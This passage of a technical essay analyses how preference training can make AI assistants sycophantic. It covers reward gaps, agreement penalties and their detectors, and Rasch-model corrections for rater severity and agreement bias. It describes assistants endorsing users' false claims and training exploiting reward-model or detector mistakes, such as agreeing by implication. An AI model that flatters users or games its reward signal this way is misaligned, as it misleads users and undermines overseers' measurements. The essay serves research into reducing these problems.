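Shapira and colleagues also show that strong training can reduce sycophancy even when weak training increases it, if a few corrections earn exceptionally high rewards. The average gap is therefore a reliable guide only for weak training. For stronger training, developers should put the full spread of rewards into the odds formula, using the $\beta$ they plan to train with.

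### Where the theory may fail

The equation linking raters' choices to the reward gap assumes infinite data and a reward model that can fit the choices perfectly. Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the statistic is +0.32 but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards favour correction by 0.07.

They also prove that a large enough statistic guarantees a positive gap despite such errors, but the condition is strict. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.5 is enough only when the reward model's predictions are off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average.

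The formula for the assistant assumes perfect optimization. Real training algorithms only approximate this, and they may find responses that exploit unrelated mistakes in the reward model. Either problem could make the change in sycophancy larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias, because a reward model with more data would learn the raters' preference for agreement more precisely. Checking raters against one another wouldn't remove it either if they all have the same bias, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues can result from shared working conditions.

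### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions from public test sets. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the assistant's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

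Corrective responses had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing responses had it on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging or assertive style as well as more agreement, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the theory poorly. In one listed template the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

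The researchers next tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Selection depends only on how the responses rank, so even a tiny difference in reward can have a large effect. If 20% of a model's responses agree with the user and all of them score just above every correction, the best of eight will agree 83% of the time.

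As predicted, choosing from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on prompts where it favoured correction. A version of the same starting model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall.

These tests support the step from reward to behaviour, but they don't test the step from raters to reward because the researchers never calculated the bias statistic from the human comparisons used to train the reward models. Some of the gaps could come from reward models that failed to recognize the right answer.

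Preference training also seems to explain only part of the sycophancy in finished models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy tests. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in another four. After the earlier stage of training on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

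This is compatible with the theory, which allows training to push in either direction. A small change in percentage points can also be a substantial push when the starting rate is high. On questions of opinion, preference training raised the score of one model, Tülu 3, from 84.8% to 92.0%, which doubles the odds of agreeing. Still, if most sycophancy is present before preference training begins, better human comparisons alone are unlikely to remove it.

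### The penalty that stops the increase

The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the response endorses the user's false claim and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The reward is unchanged on prompts with no false claim.

In the simple example, the penalty reduces the reward gap from 0.5 to $0.5 - \lambda$, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta(0.5 - \lambda)}$. The odds stay the same only if the penalty is 0.5, which makes this factor 1. The assistant then still agrees with the false belief 20% of the time after training.

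When rewards vary within each group, the required penalty is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ over agreeing responses}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r} \text{ over corrections}}\right\}$$

The maximum sets the penalty to zero for prompts on which training already reduces agreement. In the medicine example, the formula gives a penalty of 0.57 at $\beta = 2$, but someone looking only at the average reward gap of −0.13 would wrongly conclude that none was needed.

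Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in agreement. It subtracts the same amount from the reward for every agreeing response, so the relative likelihood of responses within each group, agreeing or correcting, stays what the original reward would have made it. The model therefore keeps what it learned about tone or clarity within each group.

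Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. The single penalty keeps the average agreement rate from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that starts out agreeing with 80% of false claims can go on doing so. That is a serious limitation given what Yang and colleagues found. A larger penalty can bring sycophancy below its starting level. In the simple example, cutting agreement from 20% to 5% would take a penalty of about 1.3.

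### Tests of agreement penalties

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, so its benefits remain theoretical. Their main precedent is *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to give each response a sycophancy score. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward.

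The researchers tested the penalty on feedback about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses and measured how much more positive the feedback became when the user claimed to like the poem. Selecting from more responses made the feedback more sycophantic with the original reward, which came from a model called UltraRM, but less sycophantic with the penalty.

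A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and reduced it further with it. Papadatos and Freedman suggest this may be because its training data came entirely from AI judgments. The experiment showed that a penalty can work, but the researchers didn't train the assistant further or report whether the feedback became worse in other ways.

OpenAI has since used a related method in a commercial product. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI published no version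 trained without the signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which used reinforcement learning with a five-part reward. One part penalized hedging and agreement with an opinion that the prompt presented as an expert's. The others rewarded qualities such as following the evidence. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 15 to 17 percentage points across five models, for example from 72% to 55% in Llama 3.1.

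The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 without the agreement penalty. Its score for generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.287, while the other measures barely changed. This isolates the penalty's effect, but the score is calculated much like the penalty, so the test mostly confirms that training reduced what it penalized. The full method did not reduce two subtler kinds of sycophancy: accepting a user's flawed premise and siding with the user on moral questions.

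None of these tests used the formula for the smallest sufficient penalty, so we don't know whether that penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would.

### The penalty is only as good as its detector

To apply the penalty, a developer has to detect when the assistant agrees with the user and know whether the user's claim is false. If the penalty ignored whether the claim was true, it would also apply when the assistant confirmed that the earth is round. If the assistant would confirm a correct claim 80% of the time after training without a penalty, applying the 0.5 penalty with $\beta = 2$ would cut that to about 60%.

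When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it learned to penalize all agreement. They added examples in which the user made true or false claims about whether a film review was positive, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the claim was false. The final probe classified 94% of its test examples correctly.

Inside a reward model, agreement with a user's wrong answers may be hard to separate from agreement with right ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove the part of the models' activations that represented agreement with the user, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement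 with right ones or causing other problems. Subtracting a separate detector's score is a different method, but a detector that relies on the same activations could face the same difficulty.

A detector can also miss some flattery, and training will then favour whatever it misses. Suppose that before training, 20% of responses agree with a false claim, 15% openly and 5% only by implication, and the detector catches only open agreement. With the same reward gap and $\beta = 2$, agreement rises to 26% despite the 0.5 penalty that previously held it at 20%. Even a penalty large enough to eliminate open agreement would leave the assistant agreeing by implication about 15% of the time, nearly three times as often as before training.

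This is a realistic danger because explicit agreement is the easiest kind to detect. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tested another way of removing sycophancy from reward models, and measured sycophancy by searching responses for the phrase "Yes, you are right." An assistant could avoid that phrase and still describe a false belief as one side of an open debate. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as the detector, which could recognize such cases, but they warn that training may exploit its systematic mistakes too.

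Some methods avoid the detector. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) samples a group of answers to each question, along with predictions about the group's answers, and calculates the reward from both. The method uses no human preferences or correct-answer labels, yet it reduced sycophancy as much as training on correctness did. The reduction seems to come from giving rarer answers a higher reward. That makes sense for questions whose answers a program can sort and count, but it is harder to see how it would apply to praise for a poem.

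## Estimate and remove differences in severity

Besides adding an agreement penalty to the reward, developers can correct the ratings themselves before training on them. The established method in educational testing estimates how severe each rater is and removes the differences from the scores. It is useful only for pointwise ratings, because a rater's severity cancels out when the same person compares two answers. It can stop lenient raters from distorting a reward model, but it can't correct for raters' preference for agreement.

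### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard form of the model, as the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes, presents it, is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score of } k)}{P(\text{score of } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives response $n$ a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ on criterion $i$. All the terms on the right are in logits.

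| Term | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_n$ | Quality of the response | Better responses get higher scores |
| $\delta_i$ | Difficulty of the criterion | High scores are rarer on hard criteria |
| $\alpha_j$ | Severity of the rater | Positive for harsh raters, negative for lenient ones |
| $\tau_k$ | Threshold between $k-1$ and $k$ | Some steps on the scale are harder to reach than others |

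With a single criterion and only thumbs up or down, we can set the difficulty and the threshold to zero, so the log-odds of a thumbs up are $\theta_n - \alpha_j$. A rater with a severity of −1 gives a response of quality 0 a thumbs up 73% of the time, because the log-odds are 0 − (−1) = 1. A rater with a severity of +1 gives the same response a thumbs up 27% of the time. Adding each rater's severity back to the log-odds removes this difference and gives a quality of 0 in both cases.

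The same difference in severity has less effect on an excellent response. If the quality is 3, the lenient rater gives a thumbs up 98% of the time and the severe rater 88%, so the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points from a lenient rater's average would correct some responses too much and others too little. The model avoids this by subtracting on the logit scale.

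### Record the raters and make them overlap

Developers have to store a rater identifier with every score, which can be a random code instead of a name. If they keep only the average score for each response, they can't estimate each rater's severity later.

Raters also need to score some of the same responses. The invented example below uses plain scores to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
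|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Rater 2 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Raw average | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Adjusted score | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Both raters scored answer B, and Rater 1 scored it two points higher. Subtracting one point from Rater 1's scores and adding one to Rater 2's puts them on the same scale, and C then scores as high as A.

If Rater 1 and Rater 2 hadn't both scored answer B, we couldn't tell whether A was better than C or Rater 1 was more generous than Rater 2. More raters wouldn't help if they formed two groups with no responses in common. We could add any number to both the severity of every rater in one group and the quality of every response they scored without changing the difference $\theta_n - \alpha_j$ or any predicted score. We therefore couldn't determine from the data which number was right. Eckes warns that comparing severities across such groups would be misleading.

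The overlap can be small and indirect. In one of Eckes's examples, four raters score ten test-takers. All four score the last test-taker, and only one rater scores each of the others. This links everyone with 13 assignments instead of 40. Another of his designs collects more scores but does not link everyone, because it splits the raters into two separate pairs.

In a German-language writing test with 18 raters, two people scored each essay, but the pairs did not link all the raters. The organizers therefore had one rater score two extra essays from each of the other 17. Those 34 readings, out of 648, linked all 18 raters. Without that rater, the others would have formed three unconnected groups.

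Linking raters through so few shared responses is risky. If Rater 2 misread answer B and scored it one point too low, answer C would be a point too high relative to A. Developers should have raters score many of the same responses, of varied quality, including answers to questions where the user expressed no opinion, so that a preference for agreement isn't mistaken for leniency.

When raters can't score the same responses, the next best option is to assign responses at random, so that an analyst can assume each group of raters scored equally good responses on average. This works for paid annotators but usually not for chatbot users, who rate only the answers in their own conversations. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public are therefore the hardest to correct, and they are also where leniency is most likely to cause problems.

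### Fit the model and check the raters

Before fitting the model, the analyst must choose between shared thresholds and a separate set for each rater. Shared thresholds assume that all raters use the steps of the scale in the same way. Rater-specific thresholds can accommodate a rater who avoids extreme scores, but a seven-point scale then requires six thresholds for every rater instead of six in total. Shared thresholds are safer when each rater has given few scores.

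Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes how the software fits the model by adjusting its estimates until the expected total score for each rater and each response matches the actual total. It uses only the scores that exist, so nobody has to fill in missing ones.

The analyst also has to choose the zero point of the severity scale, usually the raters' average severity. A rater with a severity of 0 is then average for this pool, even if the whole pool is too generous. Correcting leniency shared by the whole pool requires outside information. Eckes suggests benchmark ratings, which work like anchor items.

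A severity estimate needs a fair amount of data. In the German test, the standard error was 0.15 logits for a rater with 204 ratings and 0.30 for one with 60. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains less information than one of those ratings. Even under ideal conditions, the standard error from $n$ thumbs ratings is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 logits for 100 ratings and 1 logit for four.

The next step is to check whether each rater behaves as the model assumes. For every score, the software calculates a standardized residual:

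$$z = \frac{x - e}{\sqrt{w}}$$

Here $x$ is the actual score, $e$ is the expected score and $w$ is the variance that the model predicts. The average of $z^2$ over a rater's scores is called outfit. Infit is a weighted version that is less affected by a few very unexpected scores. Both should be close to 1.

When the lenient rater from the thumbs example rates the response of quality 0, $z^2$ is 0.37 for a thumbs up and 2.72 for a thumbs down. These happen 73% and 27% of the time, so the average is exactly 1. A very lenient rater can therefore fit the model perfectly, as long as the leniency is consistent.

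John Michael Linacre, who developed the model, treats values from 0.5 to 1.5 as useful, while other specialists prefer 0.7 to 1.3. A high value means the rater scores erratically. A low value means the scores vary too little, which can indicate central tendency, a halo effect or two raters copying each other.

Simple agreement rates are a poor substitute for these checks. The two harshest raters in the German test gave the same level to 60% of the essays they shared, the second-highest rate among 14 pairs, because they were equally harsh. One of them and a lenient colleague agreed only 24% of the time, even though they ranked the essays fairly similarly.

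Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, tested whether a model can recognize raters whose behaviour is known in advance. They had ten students score essays and told some to be strict, lenient or hasty. Their model, a more flexible version of the standard many-facet Rasch model, correctly identified the two strict raters and the lenient one. But it did not identify the three hasty raters, who had at most 15 seconds per essay, as inconsistent, so statistics like these may miss careless annotators.

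Removing raters just because they fit the model badly is also dangerous. If nine in ten annotators reward flattery, the model will predict high scores for flattering answers, and the honest tenth annotator will look erratic. Developers should read some of the surprising scores and compare them with anchor items before dropping anyone.

### Replace raw averages with adjusted quality

The estimate of $\theta_n$ can replace the raw average as the target for a reward model. The software can also convert the estimate to the original scale as a fair average, the score expected from a rater of average severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses fair averages from 12 raters as reference scores for essays by language learners.

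In the German test, one candidate happened to get the two most severe raters. The candidate's raw average of 4.33 rounds to the second-highest level, but the fair average of 4.84 rounds to the highest. The correction changed the final level of 53 candidates, or about one in six, moving 41 down and 12 up, even though raw and fair averages had a correlation of 0.96 across all candidates. Eckes describes this as preventing possible misclassification. That's plausible, but it depends on the model being right, since the analysis had no independent measure of how well the candidates wrote.

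The correction can fail when a response has few ratings. If its only rating is a thumbs up, the standard estimate of its quality is infinite, because nothing in the data limits how high it can go. A Bayesian version avoids this by assuming a distribution of quality in advance, such as a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one logit. Under that assumption, a single thumbs up from the lenient rater raises the estimate to about 0.26, and one from the severe rater raises it to about 0.59. A thumbs down from the lenient rater lowers the estimate more than one from the severe rater does.

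### A test on news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's study comes closest to using this correction on human feedback. They reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries for OpenAI. The summaries came from 17 AI systems, some of them variants of the same model, as well as from human writers and a simple rule that copies an article's first three sentences. The raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

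Only 371 summaries had scores from at least two people. Agreement on those, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more than small ones. These values are low partly because most raters gave many 7s, which raises the agreement expected by chance. For accuracy, the two scores were identical 68.5% of the time.

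The model had separate thresholds for each rater, so it adjusted for central tendency as well as severity. One rater stood out as both severe and reluctant to use the ends of the scale.

The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. By raw average, T5 was the best AI system, followed by a model trained on example summaries of news articles and then one trained on human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some summarizers had received high scores only because their raters were lenient.

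If that's right, developers who use raw averages could pick the wrong model. But there is good reason to doubt it, because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each summarizer, and separately fitted scales don't automatically share a zero point. Suppose two summarizers are equally good, with a true quality of 0. Raters with severities of 0 and +2 score the first, and raters with severities of −2 and 0 score the second. If each analysis sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, the first summarizer appears to have a quality of −1 and the second +1. That gap comes entirely from the difference in leniency that the analysis was supposed to remove.

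The units can also differ, because Rasch models measure quality relative to the randomness in the ratings. A logit may therefore represent a larger difference in quality where raters are less consistent.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the summarizer as another term in a joint model, but they couldn't estimate it. One possible reason is that each summary comes from only one summarizer, so raising a summarizer's term and lowering the quality of all its summaries by the same amount would leave every prediction unchanged. They might have succeeded by leaving that term out, fitting all the summaries together, and then averaging the quality estimates for each summarizer.

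The way OpenAI collected the ratings is another reason for caution. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of every article they worked on, so a lenient rater would have raised all the summarizers by similar amounts. The new ranking may reflect differences between the separate scales, or raters who were harsher on some summarizers than on others, rather than general leniency. Some of the change had nothing to do with raters, because one of the models trained on human feedback had already moved from third place to second among the AI systems when the researchers fitted a statistical model with no rater terms.

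The study shows that the method can run on this kind of data and find raters who need attention. But nobody retrained a reward model on the adjusted scores, so the study doesn't show that the correction produces better summaries or a less sycophantic chatbot.

### Hate speech scores that trained a neural network

In a larger project, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues did train a neural network on Rasch scores. They collected 50,070 social media comments and recruited 11,143 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. A Rasch model combined the answers into one score, on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

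The researchers planned for linkage from the start. Each annotator labelled 26 comments. Six came from a shared reference set that covered the whole scale, and the other 20 were ordinary comments, each labelled by four annotators. Every annotator therefore saw both mild and extreme comments, and all 11,143 annotators were linked in one network. With 260 answers from each person, the model could estimate severity well. About 94% of the variation in the severity estimates reflected real differences between annotators, and the rest was measurement error.

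The team then trained networks to predict a comment's score from its text. The best version took the text and the annotator's estimated severity as inputs, predicted the answers to the ten questions, and converted them into a Rasch score.

| Method | Correlation with the Rasch score |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw's existing toxicity detector | 0.655 |
| Network that predicted the score directly | 0.839 |
| Network that predicted the ten answers first | 0.843 |

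These results show that a network can learn severity-adjusted scores from text, but not how much the adjustment helped. The team measured every method against the adjusted score and reported no network trained on raw averages. Jigsaw's detector did worse, but its designers built it to measure something else. The adjustment may have changed little here. Kennedy and colleagues assigned comments at random and collected four sets of labels for most, so differences in severity would mostly have added noise.

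Using rater severity as an input could still be valuable for reward models. A developer could give the reward model each rater's severity during training, then set severity to the average when scoring new answers. This would work even when a response has only one rating, as long as the raters have rated enough other responses in common.

### Language models differ in severity too

AI models now supply much of the feedback used in training, and their severity can vary more than that of human raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. On English essays, the most lenient and harshest models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human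 raters differed by about 1%.

People often choose an AI judge by checking how well its scores correlate with human scores. That check would not have revealed the problem, because all 12 models had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them steadier but no more accurate.

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Among ten earlier models, they recommended GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their accuracy and relatively small rater effects. Such results become outdated quickly because severity can change whenever a developer updates a model. All five updates that Sunkavalli tested changed severity. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

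If one version of one model scores every response, its severity is harmless because it affects all the responses to a prompt alike. Severity becomes a problem when a developer switches versions partway through or combines AI scores with human ones. If the new version had scored only the most recent answers, they would have looked much worse than the old ones. Sunkavalli recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays, because the model behind a given name can change. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100.

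Comparing the severity of human and AI raters also requires a common scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries, so a severity of 0.5 in one analysis needn't mean the same as 0.5 in the other. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) links the two scales by having nine language models label 70 reference comments from the hate speech corpus, with the comments' scores fixed at the values from human annotators. All nine models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the typical person did. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be closer to people in severity (r = 0.52 between capability and severity).

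An AI rater's severity can also depend on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to call comments hateful. For one of them, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. A severity estimate therefore applies only to the model and prompt used to produce it.

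In the same study, the models' close agreement about whether comments called for violence also hid a problem. Their thresholds for that question were out of order, which suggests that they weren't using its five answer options as a consistent scale.

### Simpler corrections and when they mislead

Many developers will want something easier than a Rasch model. A popular choice is to standardize scores within each rater:

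$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j}{\text{SD}_j}$$

Standardizing a rater's scores means subtracting the rater's average from each score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have often done this with human scores. It corrects for leniency and for how widely a rater spreads their scores, and it doesn't require raters to score any of the same items.

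However, standardizing assumes that all raters scored equally good work. Suppose one perfectly accurate rater scores answers worth 6, 5 and 4, and another scores answers worth 4, 3 and 2. Standardizing turns both sets of scores into +1, 0 and −1, so an answer worth 4 gets −1 from the first rater and +1 from the second, although neither made a mistake. If one team rated only an excellent model's answers and another rated only a poor model's, standardizing would make the two models look equally good.

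Random assignment prevents such systematic errors, but a rater's average is still unreliable when the batch is small. If the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of one point, the average quality of three randomly chosen answers has a standard deviation of 0.58 points. Subtracting a rater's average adds an error of that size. If raters' leniency varies by only 0.3 points, the correction adds more error than it removes. If we ignore random scoring errors, the correction starts to help once each rater has scored about 11 answers, and it works well with 100.

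Peer review at scientific conferences is a hard case because each reviewer reads only a few papers. In a simulation with 100 reviewers and 100 papers, *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) standardized each reviewer's three scores and found that this could reduce error significantly compared with averaging the raw scores. But the simulated reviewers distorted a paper's quality by multiplying it by one number and adding another, which is exactly the kind of distortion that standardizing corrects. That standardizing helped with only three scores per reviewer also suggests that the simulated reviewers differed a lot. Real reviewers may not meet these conditions, so standardizing may help less with their scores.

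*Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) describes three kinds of assumption about reviewers. The simplest is that each reviewer has a constant leniency, as in the example with answers A, B and C. A more flexible assumption also lets each reviewer stretch or compress the scale. The most cautious allows almost any distortion and uses only the order in which a reviewer ranked the papers. This protects against strange uses of the scale but ignores how much better one paper was than another. The paper proposes a least-squares method that can handle different kinds of distortion, and finds that the method's success depends on which reviewers read which papers.

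Sunkavalli compared several corrections on the Portuguese essays, calibrating each AI judge with 100 human-scored essays and testing the result on other essays.

| Correction | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average difference from human scores | 160 |
| Also adjust how widely the judge spreads its scores | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 178 |

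The most flexible method did worse than the simpler ones because it fitted chance patterns in the 100 essays. The difference between the middle two methods was too small to be conclusive. Ten human-scored essays were enough to get most of the benefit, bringing the error down to 167.

Even so, a large error remained. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge had failed 56% of all the essays despite passing human scores. Subtracting its average difference cut these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Some of that error may come from the human scores, which were taken from essay-correction websites, with only one set of scores per essay.

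Subtracting a constant from a rater's scores also fails when the rater's severity depends on the quality of the answer. On two of four sets of English essays, all 11 judges tested were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. On another set, most judges did the opposite. Developers should therefore first check whether a rater's error is about the same for good and bad answers.

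### What more elaborate models add

The standard Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Uto and Ueno's generalized version adds a consistency parameter for each rater, so an erratic rater's scores count for less. In their simulation, they made 60% of the raters both erratic and prone to overusing a few scores. Their model's error in estimating ability was 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for a Rasch model with rater-specific thresholds. When only 20% of the raters overused a few scores and none were erratic, the simpler model did just as well. Uto and Ueno note that extra parameters improve accuracy only if the better fit outweighs the error added by having less data to estimate each one.

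A rater's severity can also change during the work. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) describes a model in which a rater's severity toward one item can depend on the item before it, and the rater's ability to tell good from bad can change over time. This could matter for annotators, who may get tired or judge an ordinary answer harshly after an excellent one. To use such a model, a developer would have to record the order in which each annotator saw the answers.

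Hierarchical models help avoid overstating how precise an estimate is. The standard model treats every new rating as fresh evidence, even if others have already scored the same work. But a hundred people rating one essay can't tell us how well the student would write another. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, report that the standard model can exaggerate its precision with as few as two raters per answer. The same problem arises when a developer has many ratings of a few responses and wants to know how good a chatbot is in general.

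To solve this, their model first estimates an "ideal rating" for each piece of work, then uses those ratings to estimate the student's ability. More raters make the ideal rating more certain, but only more work from the student can make the estimate of ability fully precise. Uto and Ueno object that estimating a separate ideal rating for every piece of work can reduce accuracy when data are scarce.

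Patz and colleagues describe the "ideal" rating as a kind of consensus among the raters, so even this rating would include any preference for agreement that they share.

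## Correct a preference for agreement

Severity corrections can't remove a preference for agreement because they give each rater a single number that applies to every response. An analyst can add a second number for each rater that applies only to responses that agree with the user, but it measures only how much that rater rewards agreement relative to the others. A reward model also learns the preference for agreement that the whole pool shares, and a developer needs information from outside the pool to measure it.

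### Add an agreement term to the rater model

For pointwise ratings, the many-facet Rasch model gains one term at the end:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score of } k)}{P(\text{score of } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k + \gamma_j a_n$$

The first four terms are unchanged. The new indicator $a_n$ is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and $\gamma_j$ is rater $j$'s agreement preference in logits. Suppose a rater of average severity has an agreement preference of 0.8 and can only give a thumbs up or down. If a response has quality 0, this rater gives it a thumbs up 50% of the time when it doesn't agree with the user and 69% when it does.

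Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)* describes two ways to handle such interactions, using raters and test items as its example. The program can report the interactions without changing the quality estimates, which is enough to find raters who need attention. Alternatively, the analyst can let the interactions change the estimates by including them in the model, with their average set to zero. Each rater's term then shows only how that rater differs from the others.

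In a pairwise comparison, the rater's severity cancels out but the agreement term remains:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A preferred to B})}{P(\text{B preferred to A})} = r_A - r_B + \gamma_j (a_A - a_B)$$

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a term like this to direct preference optimization, for any feature the developer names in advance. If both responses agree with the user, or neither does, the term is zero and the comparison counts as usual. If a rater who likes agreement picks the agreeing response, the comparison influences training less, because the rater's preference already explains part of the choice. If the same rater picks the correction, the comparison influences training more.

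Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a more general form. Their reward model learns a set of features from the comparisons and gives each rater a separate weight for each feature, so every comparison needs a rater identifier. They designed the model to adapt to individual users, which could give people who like agreement even more of it. A developer who wants less sycophancy would instead have to remove the weight on agreement before scoring responses. That is easier when the developer has specified the agreement feature, because a learned feature may mix agreement with other things.

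### Why the shared part stays in the reward

Suppose three raters favor agreement by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 logits. They compare an answer that corrects the user with one that agrees, and the correcting answer is really better by 0.3 logits.

| Rater | True agreement preference | Log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer | Preference after centring on zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 | −0.3 |
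| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.3 + 0.8 = +0.5 | +0.3 |

An analyst sees only the raters' choices. The centred preferences fit those choices perfectly if the agreeing answer is better by 0.2 logits, because 0.2 − 0.3, 0.2 + 0 and 0.2 + 0.3 give the same log-odds as before. The analyst has correctly found that Rater 3 likes agreement more than Rater 1. But the raters' shared preference for agreement, 0.5 logits, is now counted as part of the agreeing answer's quality, and a reward model trained on these estimates would score the flattering answer higher.

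The same thing happens with any number of raters. We can add a constant $c$ to the reward of every agreeing response and subtract it from every rater's preference, and no predicted choice changes:

$$(r_{\text{agree}} + c) - r_{\text{correct}} + (\gamma_j - c) = r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}} + \gamma_j$$

Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the differences between annotators' preferences but not the average preference. Even the differences can be determined only if annotators are linked by shared pairs in which only one response has the feature.

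Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove the equivalent for pointwise ratings. They study Community Notes, where volunteers on X rate proposed notes that fact-check posts. Its core model treats each rating as the note's quality plus the rater's political leaning multiplied by the note's leaning. In their example, note A is better and leans left (−1), while note B leans right (+1). The table shows the effect of moving the "neutral" point one unit to the right.

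| | True neutral point | Neutral point moved right |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of note A | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Quality of note B | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Leaning of a right-wing reviewer | 2 | 1 |
| That reviewer's rating of A | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 |
| That reviewer's rating of B | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 | 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 |

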